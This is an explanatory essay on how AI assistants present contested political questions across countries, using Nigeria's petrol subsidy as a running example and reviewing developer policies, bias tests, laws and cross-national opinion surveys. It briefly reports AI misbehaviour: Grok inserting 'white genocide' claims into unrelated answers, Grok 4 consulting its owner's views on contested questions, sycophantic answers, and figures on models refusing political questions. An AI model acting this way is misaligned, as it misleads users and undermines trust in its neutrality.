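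Wikipedia instead follows the principle of due weight, under which an article should represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view held by a tiny minority may get no space, so the article on the Earth doesn't present a flat Earth as one of two options. An assistant following this principle would give each view space in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence. Stray describes maximum equal approval as a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but the two can conflict, because equal approval gives a small side the same say as a large one.

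Due weight doesn't settle whose acceptance counts. Wikipedia's editors go by reliable sources, and explicitly not by what the public thinks. That works well for the shape of the Earth, on which specialists everywhere agree. On Nigerian petrol, an IMF report, a Lagos newspaper and a university study could all be reliable, but an editor who read mostly one kind of source would get a different idea of the mainstream from an editor who read another. The assistant therefore needs a reference population, the group of people whose opinions it counts when deciding which views are mainstream.

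The choice can reverse an answer. Suppose three positions on the subsidy have the support shown below, and an assistant has 400 words to divide among them. The percentages are invented.

| Position | Share at home | Words | Share among specialists abroad | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the subsidy in full | 60% | 240 | 10% | 40 |
| Support only Nigerian refineries | 35% | 140 | 30% | 120 |
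| Keep the subsidy ended | 5% | 20 | 60% | 240 |

Readers of the first version will think it eccentric to keep the subsidy ended, and readers of the second will think it eccentric to restore it. Both versions follow the rule exactly, and each would look balanced to people from the population the assistant counted.

Averaging the two populations looks like a fair compromise. If λ is the weight on opinion at home, a position's share of the space is

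λ × (share at home) + (1 − λ) × (share abroad)

With λ at one half, the three positions get 35, 32.5 and 32.5 per cent of the space, which is almost equal. But the idea of due weight gives no reason to set λ at one half. Restoring the subsidy gets more space than keeping it ended whenever λ is above about 0.48, so a small change in λ can change which position leads.

A minimum size for inclusion has the same problem. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation: an answer with room for k positions must include the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. If there is room for three, a group needs at least a third of the population to qualify. Restoring the subsidy and supporting the refineries would both qualify at home, but the only position to qualify abroad would be not restoring the subsidy. A position with 5 per cent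 support would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for at least 20.

Dividing space among perspectives is easier if the assistant handles each part of the question separately. It can use specialists as the reference population for what a subsidy causes, and Nigerians as the reference population for which goals matter most. It should also name the group it is counting, such as "most Nigerians" or "most economists who study subsidies", because "most people agree" leaves the group unclear.

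### False balance, length and evasion

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral. A moderate view between left and right is still a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings produced by people with opinions. But the researchers follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and compare eight ways of getting closer to it.

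| Technique | What it could mean for Nigerian petrol | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | Explain how petrol prices work, without answering | Clarity, user's control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out all the reasonable positions | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Take a position and label its lean | Safety, fairness |
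| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone much the same answer, whoever they are | User's control |
| Reflective neutrality | Give each user a model that shares their lean | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publish the lean of the model as a whole | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let people choose among models with different leans | Safety, clarity |

An assistant could combine several of these approaches by setting out the main positions, giving the organiser and the investor the same facts, and labelling any judgements as its own. Matching each user with a like-minded model would be a poor default because it would deliberately reproduce the sycophancy found in earlier tests.

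A balanced answer can still change someone's vote. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A student who learns that rich households buy the most petrol may turn against the petrol subsidy, even though the assistant did not intend this. Trying to prevent such effects would be worse because, as Stray points out, a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie.

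A more serious worry is false balance, which means presenting a weak claim as the equal of a strong one. Some newspapers did this when they set a climate scientist against a sceptic and left readers to assume that experts were evenly split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they noted in 2024 that models did this badly. It also helps to separate settled findings from disputed questions. An assistant can state once, as a fact, that richer households buy more petrol, and then present the competing views on what Nigeria should do about it.

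Maximum equal approval needs a similar safeguard. Stray and colleagues limited their test to issues that depend on values, and they expect people to reject misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards the truth. They haven't tested this, and seeking approval could also push answers away from the truth. Supporters of the subsidy may prefer an answer that leaves out who benefits most, and the government's supporters may prefer one that doesn't address where the savings went. A developer could reduce this risk by maximising equal approval only among answers that state the main established facts.

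Length is easier to manage. Fisher and colleagues warn that plural answers become wordy and can overload the reader, and the coverage benchmark rewards models for adding more views. Participants in that study held 17 viewpoints on police funding, too many to include in a reply to a short question. But the answers that did best on maximum equal approval consisted of two short paragraphs and a closing sentence. For petrol, an assistant could give three positions and mention that there are variants.

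People who ask for advice may also find a plural answer evasive. One participant in the American study liked that Grok had stated its answer immediately. Another objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". A ministry analyst with a memo to finish has a stronger objection, because a list of opinions doesn't tell her what to write. A good plural answer should therefore connect each position to the priority that supports it, so that a reader who knows her priorities can see which position fits them. If the analyst says that her minister wants relief for poor households by January at the lowest cost, the assistant should recommend a policy.

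The objection about the choice of sides is the hardest to answer. An assistant that presented only the cases for restoring the subsidy and for keeping it ended would leave out Atiku's narrower plan for Nigerian refineries and the union demand for a stronger naira. It would also treat the two sides as equals, although one of them controls the government. Critics of this kind of formal equality say that it helps to preserve existing imbalances. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval protects small groups, which are often the weaker ones, and that people also disagree about which side has more power. That reply works only for groups that somebody has recognised as a side. Beninese motorists don't count as one in any Nigerian poll, so an assistant has to look for people affected by a policy as well as those who have taken a position on it.

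### A worked answer on Nigerian petrol

The five parts of the question need different sources. For the general effects of fuel subsidies, the assistant should rely on international research and the bodies that summarise it. For the current effects in Nigeria, it needs Nigerian prices, budgets and economists, and should treat the IMF's view as one informed opinion. Nigerians' own priorities are the best source on goals, and polls and the parties' arguments are evidence of them. Nigerian law and the electoral calendar matter most for feasibility. The recommendation depends on the user's priorities if the user has given any, and otherwise the assistant can say which priorities lead to which conclusion.

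For the student in Lagos, who has only asked whether Nigeria should bring back the petrol subsidy, the answer might read:

> Whether Nigeria should bring back a fuel subsidy depends mainly on whether you would rather have cheaper petrol now or more money for public services, and on whether you trust the government to spend that money well. Economists who study fuel subsidies generally find that they are expensive and that richer households get most of the money because they buy more fuel, though poor families can still be hit hard when a subsidy ends, since fares and food prices go up. Nigeria's old subsidy cost $9.7 billion in 2022, and I don't have a reliable estimate of what Atiku Abubakar's plan to support only Nigerian refineries would cost. The fall of the naira probably explains more of today's petrol price than the end of the subsidy does. In an Afrobarometer poll taken before this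 campaign, 58 per cent of Nigerians wanted the subsidy back even if that meant cuts to things like health or education. The government says the savings are already helping to pay for public services, and its critics ask where the money went. A new subsidy would have to fit the Petroleum Industry Act. The IMF prefers direct support for poor households, which would need good records and a reliable way to pay people. You have reason to keep the subsidy ended if public services matter most to you and you expect the money to reach them, and reason to support a new one if you want relief you can be sure of. I think a new subsidy should have a published cost and an end date, because the old one was easy to abuse.

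The assistant attributes the general findings to economists, the preference for cheap petrol to Nigerian respondents, and the claim about savings to the government. It gives one opinion of its own, about how to design a subsidy, and labels it as such. An answer from a single vantage point would be much shorter.

| Vantage point | Answer | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| International expert consensus | No. Keep the subsidy ended and support poor households directly. | Most Nigerians disagree, and many doubt that the savings will reach them |
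| Domestic debate, taken as public opinion | Yes. Restore it, even if other spending has to fall. | Richer households would get most of the money |
| User's framing, for a union organiser | Yes. Here is how to campaign for it. | A stronger naira might lower the price more |
| User's framing, for an investor | Watch the election, the court case and the naira. | Whether the policy would be good for Nigerians |

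The long answer suits the student because he hasn't said what he wants. The investor who wants a forecast would have little use for it, and the organiser could reasonably skip most of it, so the short answers aren't always worse.

The answer's balance also depends on choices that another writer might have made differently. The experts' finding comes before the poll, so a student who stops reading after the second paragraph will probably lean towards the IMF's position. If the poll came first, he might lean the other way. The answer also leaves out the effect on Benin to save space. A developer could check some of this by showing several versions to Nigerians who want the subsidy back and Nigerians who don't, and comparing how many on each side think each version treats their view fairly.

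## What developers and governments tell assistants to do

Most large developers have published at least some of their rules for political questions, and OpenAI's are among the most detailed. Like most such rules, they call for balance, but they don't specify which country's opinions the assistant should balance.

### OpenAI's objective point of view

OpenAI (2025) trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document describing the behaviour it wants from them. The October 2025 version has a rule headed "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The first instruction leads the model towards international expert consensus, and the second towards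 the views of several societies. A question about petrol subsidies is partly factual and partly moral, so the model has to separate the parts before it can apply either instruction.

OpenAI says that when a topic has several perspectives, its model should make the strongest case for each significant one and divide its attention according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". This is the principle of due weight, but OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Acceptance and evidential support can also conflict, as they do on the Nigerian subsidy, and OpenAI doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

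The model should drop its neutrality on fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that these are wrong, whatever the public in any country thinks. This limits how far the model can follow a domestic debate, much as Rawls limited toleration to societies that honour basic rights. Genocide and slavery are easy cases, but the death penalty is harder. Many human rights lawyers consider it a violation, while most Japanese people tell pollsters they want to keep it. A coastguard that turns back migrant boats raises the same problem. If the model counts these as violations, it has to condemn policies that elected governments defend, and otherwise it has to stay neutral.

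One of OpenAI's sample questions is whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer has a paragraph on revenue and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence about weighing goals and values. The question names no country, so the answer includes no tax rate, law or political party. The same answer would fit a user in Oslo or Lagos but wouldn't help either of them much. A Norwegian could learn more from one sentence about Norway's annual tax on net wealth, which its parties have argued about for years.

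In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. The approved answer describes a council of elders that resolves disputes under customary law, explains why communities value it, and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism for breaching national law or international human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. Answers to many policy questions could sensibly follow the approved answer's order, explaining what an institution means to the people who use it before adding outside criticism.

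The instruction behind this example is less even-handed than the answer. It calls for cultural context when the model presents "less mainstream" traditions and institutions. But in many Pashtun districts the mainstream institution is the jirga rather than the formal court, so the phrase fits the jirga only from the viewpoint of a reader who lives elsewhere.

### When a user can change the vantage point

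OpenAI makes objectivity a "user-level" default, so a user or a business can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. Weaker defaults, such as tone, can change in response to hints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the model should simply write it. A union organiser can likewise ask for the best case for cheaper petrol and get it, but the model shouldn't infer that request from the organiser's tone.

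OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the organiser's claim that ending the subsidy saved nothing. A larger revision on 29 October reorganised the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

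The October revision keeps objectivity as the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can still ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. The revision also adds guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people intend. The two instructions are compatible if the model uses a remembered detail, such as where a student lives, to select relevant facts rather than take a side.

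The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version of the Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several rules already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so these examples teach the model little about hard cases. The older examples on slavery and taxes have the same weakness. A model would learn much more about vantage points from a question on which a country's public and the world's specialists disagree, with an approved answer and an explanation.

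### The public consultation

OpenAI consulted the public on these rules in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank alternative answers to questions involving value judgments, then compared their preferences with the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the Model Spec more often than not. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and the treatment of fringe beliefs.

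In its September 2025 update, OpenAI credits public input from the exercise for several improvements, including some to the part of the Model Spec that contains the objectivity rule. But it rejected a suggestion that models should produce political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale personalised persuasion. That caution is reasonable given the experiments on voters, though it also shows that the company treats public opinion as advice and makes the decision itself.

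A survey of this size can't establish how people in one country want an assistant to discuss their politics. If its 1,000 participants were split equally among 20 countries, each country would have 50. Even if those 50 were a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage would be about 0.98/√50, or 14 percentage points. A finding that 60 per cent of Nigerians wanted the assistant to put Nigerian views first would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent.

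### Localization without changing the balance

OpenAI wants governments to adapt its models to their countries instead of building their own. Its OpenAI for Countries programme offers them localized systems, and it has piloted a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that includes the local curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows localization to affect language or tone in ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

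If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to say so in each affected response and give the type of information missing and the reason, without revealing the information. It also has to identify anything added. A user can then look elsewhere for the missing part. This requirement would be hard to meet in a country whose law also forbade the notice.

An assistant can keep the same balance across two conversations if only the user's location changes. It should give the same facts and balance in Lagos and London when asked whether Nigeria should restore its subsidy, although the student may need an explanation of bond yields and the investor may need one of the Nigeria Labour Congress. Here OpenAI's rule helps prevent the assistant from telling users in each country what they like to hear.

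Advising on policy is harder when the user doesn't name the country. A Briton and an American who each ask whether "we" should pay for healthcare mainly through taxes are asking about different systems. Hardly any leading British politician proposes abolishing the tax-funded National Health Service, while in the United States a single public insurer for everyone remains contested. An assistant that divided its answer equally between public and private funding in both countries would misrepresent the British debate. The substance of the answer also has to change, because the two countries have different costs and laws.

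OpenAI could instead have the assistant use the same method everywhere, giving each view attention in proportion to its evidence and its acceptance in the country whose policy is at issue. The results would then vary by country. This fits the rule on objectivity well and the localization policy less well. A serious drawback is that if a government has jailed the people who hold a view, few will express it, and the assistant will give it little space. A single international balance would protect that view better.

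As a workable compromise, an assistant could present the same established facts and range of reasonable positions everywhere, and describe how much support each position has in the country concerned. In Britain, it would mention private insurance as an option used elsewhere, explain its advantages and disadvantages, and add that few British politicians want it. The user would then learn about the local debate and what it leaves out.

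OpenAI's promise about balance also doesn't bind every deployment. OpenAI bans uses such as mass surveillance, manipulation at scale and eroding participation in civic processes in all deployments, but it only encourages the businesses that build on its models, and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow its commitments on localization. ChatGPT Edu, the product in the Estonian pilot, is a subscription for institutions, so following those commitments seems to be voluntary there.

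A business can also tell a model which side to take. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer has instructed the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Under OpenAI's usage policies, a finance ministry could presumably set up a chatbot that always defends ending the fuel subsidy, and a citizen who used it might mistake the ministry's view for an independent one.

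### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that deploy Claude can change these defaults within limits, for instance to offer one-sided arguments for debate practice.

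The condition about moral consensus raises the question of whose consensus matters. Hardly anyone in Swedish politics would make gay sex a crime. Almost no member of Uganda's parliament voted against a 2023 law that punishes it with long prison terms. If Claude judged consensus by opinion within each country, it would find near-agreement on opposite conclusions. OpenAI's exception for human rights would probably settle this case in favour of the Swedish view, while Claude would have to rely on its broader ethical guidance.

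Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches the evidence even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Claude therefore shouldn't simply defer to the IMF or to Nigeria's finance ministry. This gives the model's reading of the evidence more influence, which helps when an official body is wrong but does harm when the model is. An assistant that disagrees with an official position on a country's policy should therefore state that position and explain why it disagrees, so that the user can check its reasons.

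The constitution mentions that what is appropriate varies across regions, but it doesn't specify which parts of a political answer should differ between countries. As with OpenAI's policy, it would be natural to adapt laws, examples and terms, and much riskier to adapt the facts.

Some critics think the constitution is based on Western, individualist values. Under it, Claude should respect each user's autonomy, help people reason for themselves and keep its opinions private. Someone from a tradition in which elders or religious authorities guide important decisions may not regard independent judgement as the best outcome, and asking her what she personally values already assumes that the individual should decide.

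Anthropic partly answers this question in its constitution, where it asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. The second request is close to Rawls's idea of reciprocity. Respect for a user's autonomy also leaves her free to follow her elders. On national policy, balanced information would include arguments from solidarity, religious duty and social order as well as from individual freedom.

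The criticism still has some merit, because people who reject the priority of individual choice may not accept a framework that protects their view as one choice among many. Anthropic's earlier constitution, from 2023, addressed this more directly by telling the model to prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience. This rule was crude because it treated most of humanity as one audience, but a developer could test it by asking people. Anthropic admits that parts of its current constitution may later look badly mistaken.

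### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers have published less. In its overview of Gemini, Google says it aims for the assistant to offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024 Google also restricted Gemini's answers to election questions in many countries. The restriction reduces the risk of a wrong answer about when to vote, but if it extends to candidates' policies, a Nigerian voter loses a source of information just when the subsidy matters most.

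When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue. According to Meta, Llama 4 declined fewer than 2 per cent of questions on such topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Explaining two sides suits a two-party system better than most others. The Nigerian petrol debate, for example, has at least three positions.

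xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, publishes many of its system prompts. It began doing so in May 2025, after Grok had inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The episode shows how one hidden instruction about one country's politics can reach users everywhere.

In later prompts, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events, and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. Scepticism about the press is often useful, but newspapers are the main record of many countries' domestic debates, so an assistant that discounts them may have little information about what the local parties and unions want. In July 2025 users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering a contested question.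 xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, hasn't published anything as detailed as the Model Spec on how its models should weigh political views. Its Chinese terms of use prohibit content that endangers national security or undermines national unity, among other things. These prohibitions closely follow Chinese law, which is a better guide to what the company has to do.

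### How companies test for balance

Anthropic published its test of even-handedness in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same request from opposing political positions. For example, a pair might consist of a request for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and a request for one defending the Republicans'. Another model then judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and quality of argument.

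Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed answers to 97 per cent of the pairs, Grok 4 to 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94 per cent, GPT-5 to 89 per cent and Llama 4 to 66 per cent. The small differences at the top mean little, because Anthropic designed the test and one of its models graded the answers. Llama's low score does not necessarily contradict Meta's account, which dealt mainly with refusals, because a model can answer both requests in a pair while putting more effort into one.

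The even-handedness score in this test mostly measures whether a model helps equally well with either side of an issue when asked. A model could score 100 per cent by writing two excellent one-sided essays that mention no objections. Anthropic therefore counted separately how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 per cent, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same.

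OpenAI had published its own evaluation a month earlier. It used about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. A judge model checked the answers for five problems: expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, inflaming the user's view, dismissing that view, and declining to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones, particularly the liberal ones.

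OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. The figure counts all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.01 per cent of responses would be a large number of slanted answers.

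Both tests focused on the United States. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated political debates in other countries. OpenAI started with American English and reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appeared across regions. That is plausible, because a model can dismiss a user or leave out an argument in any country. But a judge who doesn't know about the refinery plan won't notice that an answer about Nigerian petrol leaves it out.

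Paired prompts also become unwieldy in countries with many parties. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n parties, so two parties make one pair, while the eight that won seats in Sweden's parliament in 2022 make 28. Testing 150 topics with a single request each would take 150 prompt pairs for two parties and 4,200 for eight. A developer could reduce the number by pairing policy positions instead of parties, but would then need Swedes to check that the positions were real.

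*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader OpenAI test, a set of scenarios that measures how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over successive models, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The test covers as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model ignores, but it includes too few examples of the objectivity rule to show whether a model applies it as well to Nigeria as to the United States.

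### What governments require

China has the most direct rules on what an assistant may say about politics. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could shape public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the authorities.

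A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers had to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer had to cover China's political system, history and culture, so a developer couldn't comply by making its model refuse every political question. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

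These rules give the assistant a national vantage point, that of the state, which also limits what parties, experts and the public can say in the domestic debate. Researchers have measured the effects on models' answers.

In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not cover assistants for private users, though a company that sells one model to everybody may find it easier to follow the same rules for all customers.

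The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. That example reflects an American dispute and doesn't apply well to other countries. India's constitution allows the state to reserve public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and other groups, and all the main parties support some form of reservation. An American diplomat who asks how India should reform reservation needs an assistant that treats it as an established part of Indian policy, with its own supporters and critics. The order doesn't forbid such an answer, but a cautious supplier might think it does.

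The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documents from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. They can ask for more if needed, such as details of system prompts and the results of bias tests. A developer's published rules therefore become part of what agencies consider when buying a model. The guidance also gives developers a reason to test for the biases that American officials care about, but not for bias in advice on other countries' policies, such as Nigeria's petrol policy.

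In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the reply violated Indian law. In response, the government advised AI companies to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and to get official permission before releasing unreliable models. It dropped the demand for permission two weeks later. A reply that cites "some experts" can follow a rule about reliable sources and still look partisan to a government whose supporters don't accept those experts as authorities.

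The European Union's AI Act has no general rule on which political views an assistant should present. It bans some harmful forms of manipulation and classifies systems intended to influence elections or how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An ordinary assistant that answers a question about fuel subsidies isn't intended to influence votes, so the developer remains largely free to choose its vantage point.

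## Whose opinions models express, by default and when told the country

Developers' published rules rarely specify whose opinions a model should treat as mainstream, so this depends largely on the model's training. Researchers measure the result by giving models opinion surveys that people around the world also answer, and checking which countries' answers the models' answers resemble. They also test whether naming a country, or asking in its language, brings a model's answers closer to those of people there.

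### How the survey method works

The best-known test of this kind is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's beliefs across the world since 1981. One question is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The comparison has four steps:

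1. Give the model a question and record the probability it assigns to each answer.
2. Work out what share of each country's respondents chose each answer.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of figures, and subtract it from 1 to get a similarity.
4. Average the similarity over all the questions.

The measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p is the model's probability for an answer, q is the country's share and m is halfway between them, then

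distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

where each sum runs over all the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the figures are identical and 1 if the model and the country have no answer in common.

Suppose the question is how much the government should do to keep petrol cheap. These figures are invented.

| Answer | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 10% | 50% | 20% |
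| A fair amount | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Not much | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Similarity to the model | | 0.61 | 0.82 |

For Country A, the halfway figures are 30, 45, 15 and 10 per cent. The two sums are 0.174 and 0.134, and their average is 0.154. The square root of that is 0.39, so the similarity is 0.61. The model's answer is closer to Country B's.

This measure ignores the order of the answers. If Country A's figures for "a great deal" and "nothing" were swapped, so that half its people wanted no help with petrol, its similarity to the model would still be 0.61. Scores also depend on the choice of questions and on how researchers extract the probabilities. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which uses GlobalOpinionQA, warns that its figures aren't comparable with those from other versions of the test.

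### What the 2023 test found

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and North Americans' ratings. When no country was named, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

The model's answers were closest to American opinion but could still be far from it. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 per cent. In the surveys, 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

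The researchers then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. Its answers became most similar to those of the country named, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. About 31 per cent of Russians considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent, although 42 per cent of Russians had chosen the latter. Its explanation was that Russians held conservative views and that Orthodox Christianity forbade sex outside marriage.

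Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages. For example, 57 per cent of Turks said the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model gave the same answer when asked in English how a Turk would respond, but it defended free speech when asked in Turkish with no country named.

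### The default in newer models

Later tests have found a similar default in many more models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 answers. All the models answered much alike wherever their developers were based, giving fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Of the 11 countries in the study, their answers best matched the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

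The same lean appears within Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the 50,116 people who took part in the latest European Social Survey. They named no country in their prompts. For each person and question, they scored agreement as

1 − (difference between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

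Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. The gap between them was 0.09, a little under half a step on a five-point question. That is modest for any one question, but it is an average over all the questions that every model answered. Adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries.

Within countries, agreement with the models was also higher among people who lived comfortably on their income than among those who struggled, and higher among the highly educated than the less educated. Protestants' agreement scores were about 0.05 higher than those of Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. A model's default opinions can therefore be closer to those of a country's professionals than to those of its poorer citizens. This matters for questions such as petrol prices, which affect the two groups differently.

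### Naming the country

Naming a country now helps considerably when the task is to describe its people. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how adults in 40 countries, including Nigeria, would divide on ten World Values Survey measures. They plotted the results on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance and participation.

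The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average error still ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

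The estimates were also out of date. For each country, Daryani and colleagues found the past survey that best matched a model's answer. On average, that survey was 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7 years older for Claude. Telling the models the year did not help. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate captured only 45 to 68 per cent of the change, depending on the model.

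Values such as religious belief usually change slowly, so a lag of several years may do little harm, but opinion on a policy can change much faster, as it did among Nigeria's presidential candidates between 2023 and 2026.

Describing a country is also easier for models than adapting to a user from it. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of asking four models 101 survey questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages.

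The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the country's real ones. Distance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the starting distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. A negative figure means the answers moved further away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
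| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country did about equally well. Even so, GPT-5.4's distance from the real answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.27. Part of that distance was unavoidable, because the models had to choose one answer, which can't match a divided public. Daryani and colleagues let their models give a percentage for each answer, which probably explains some of their better results.

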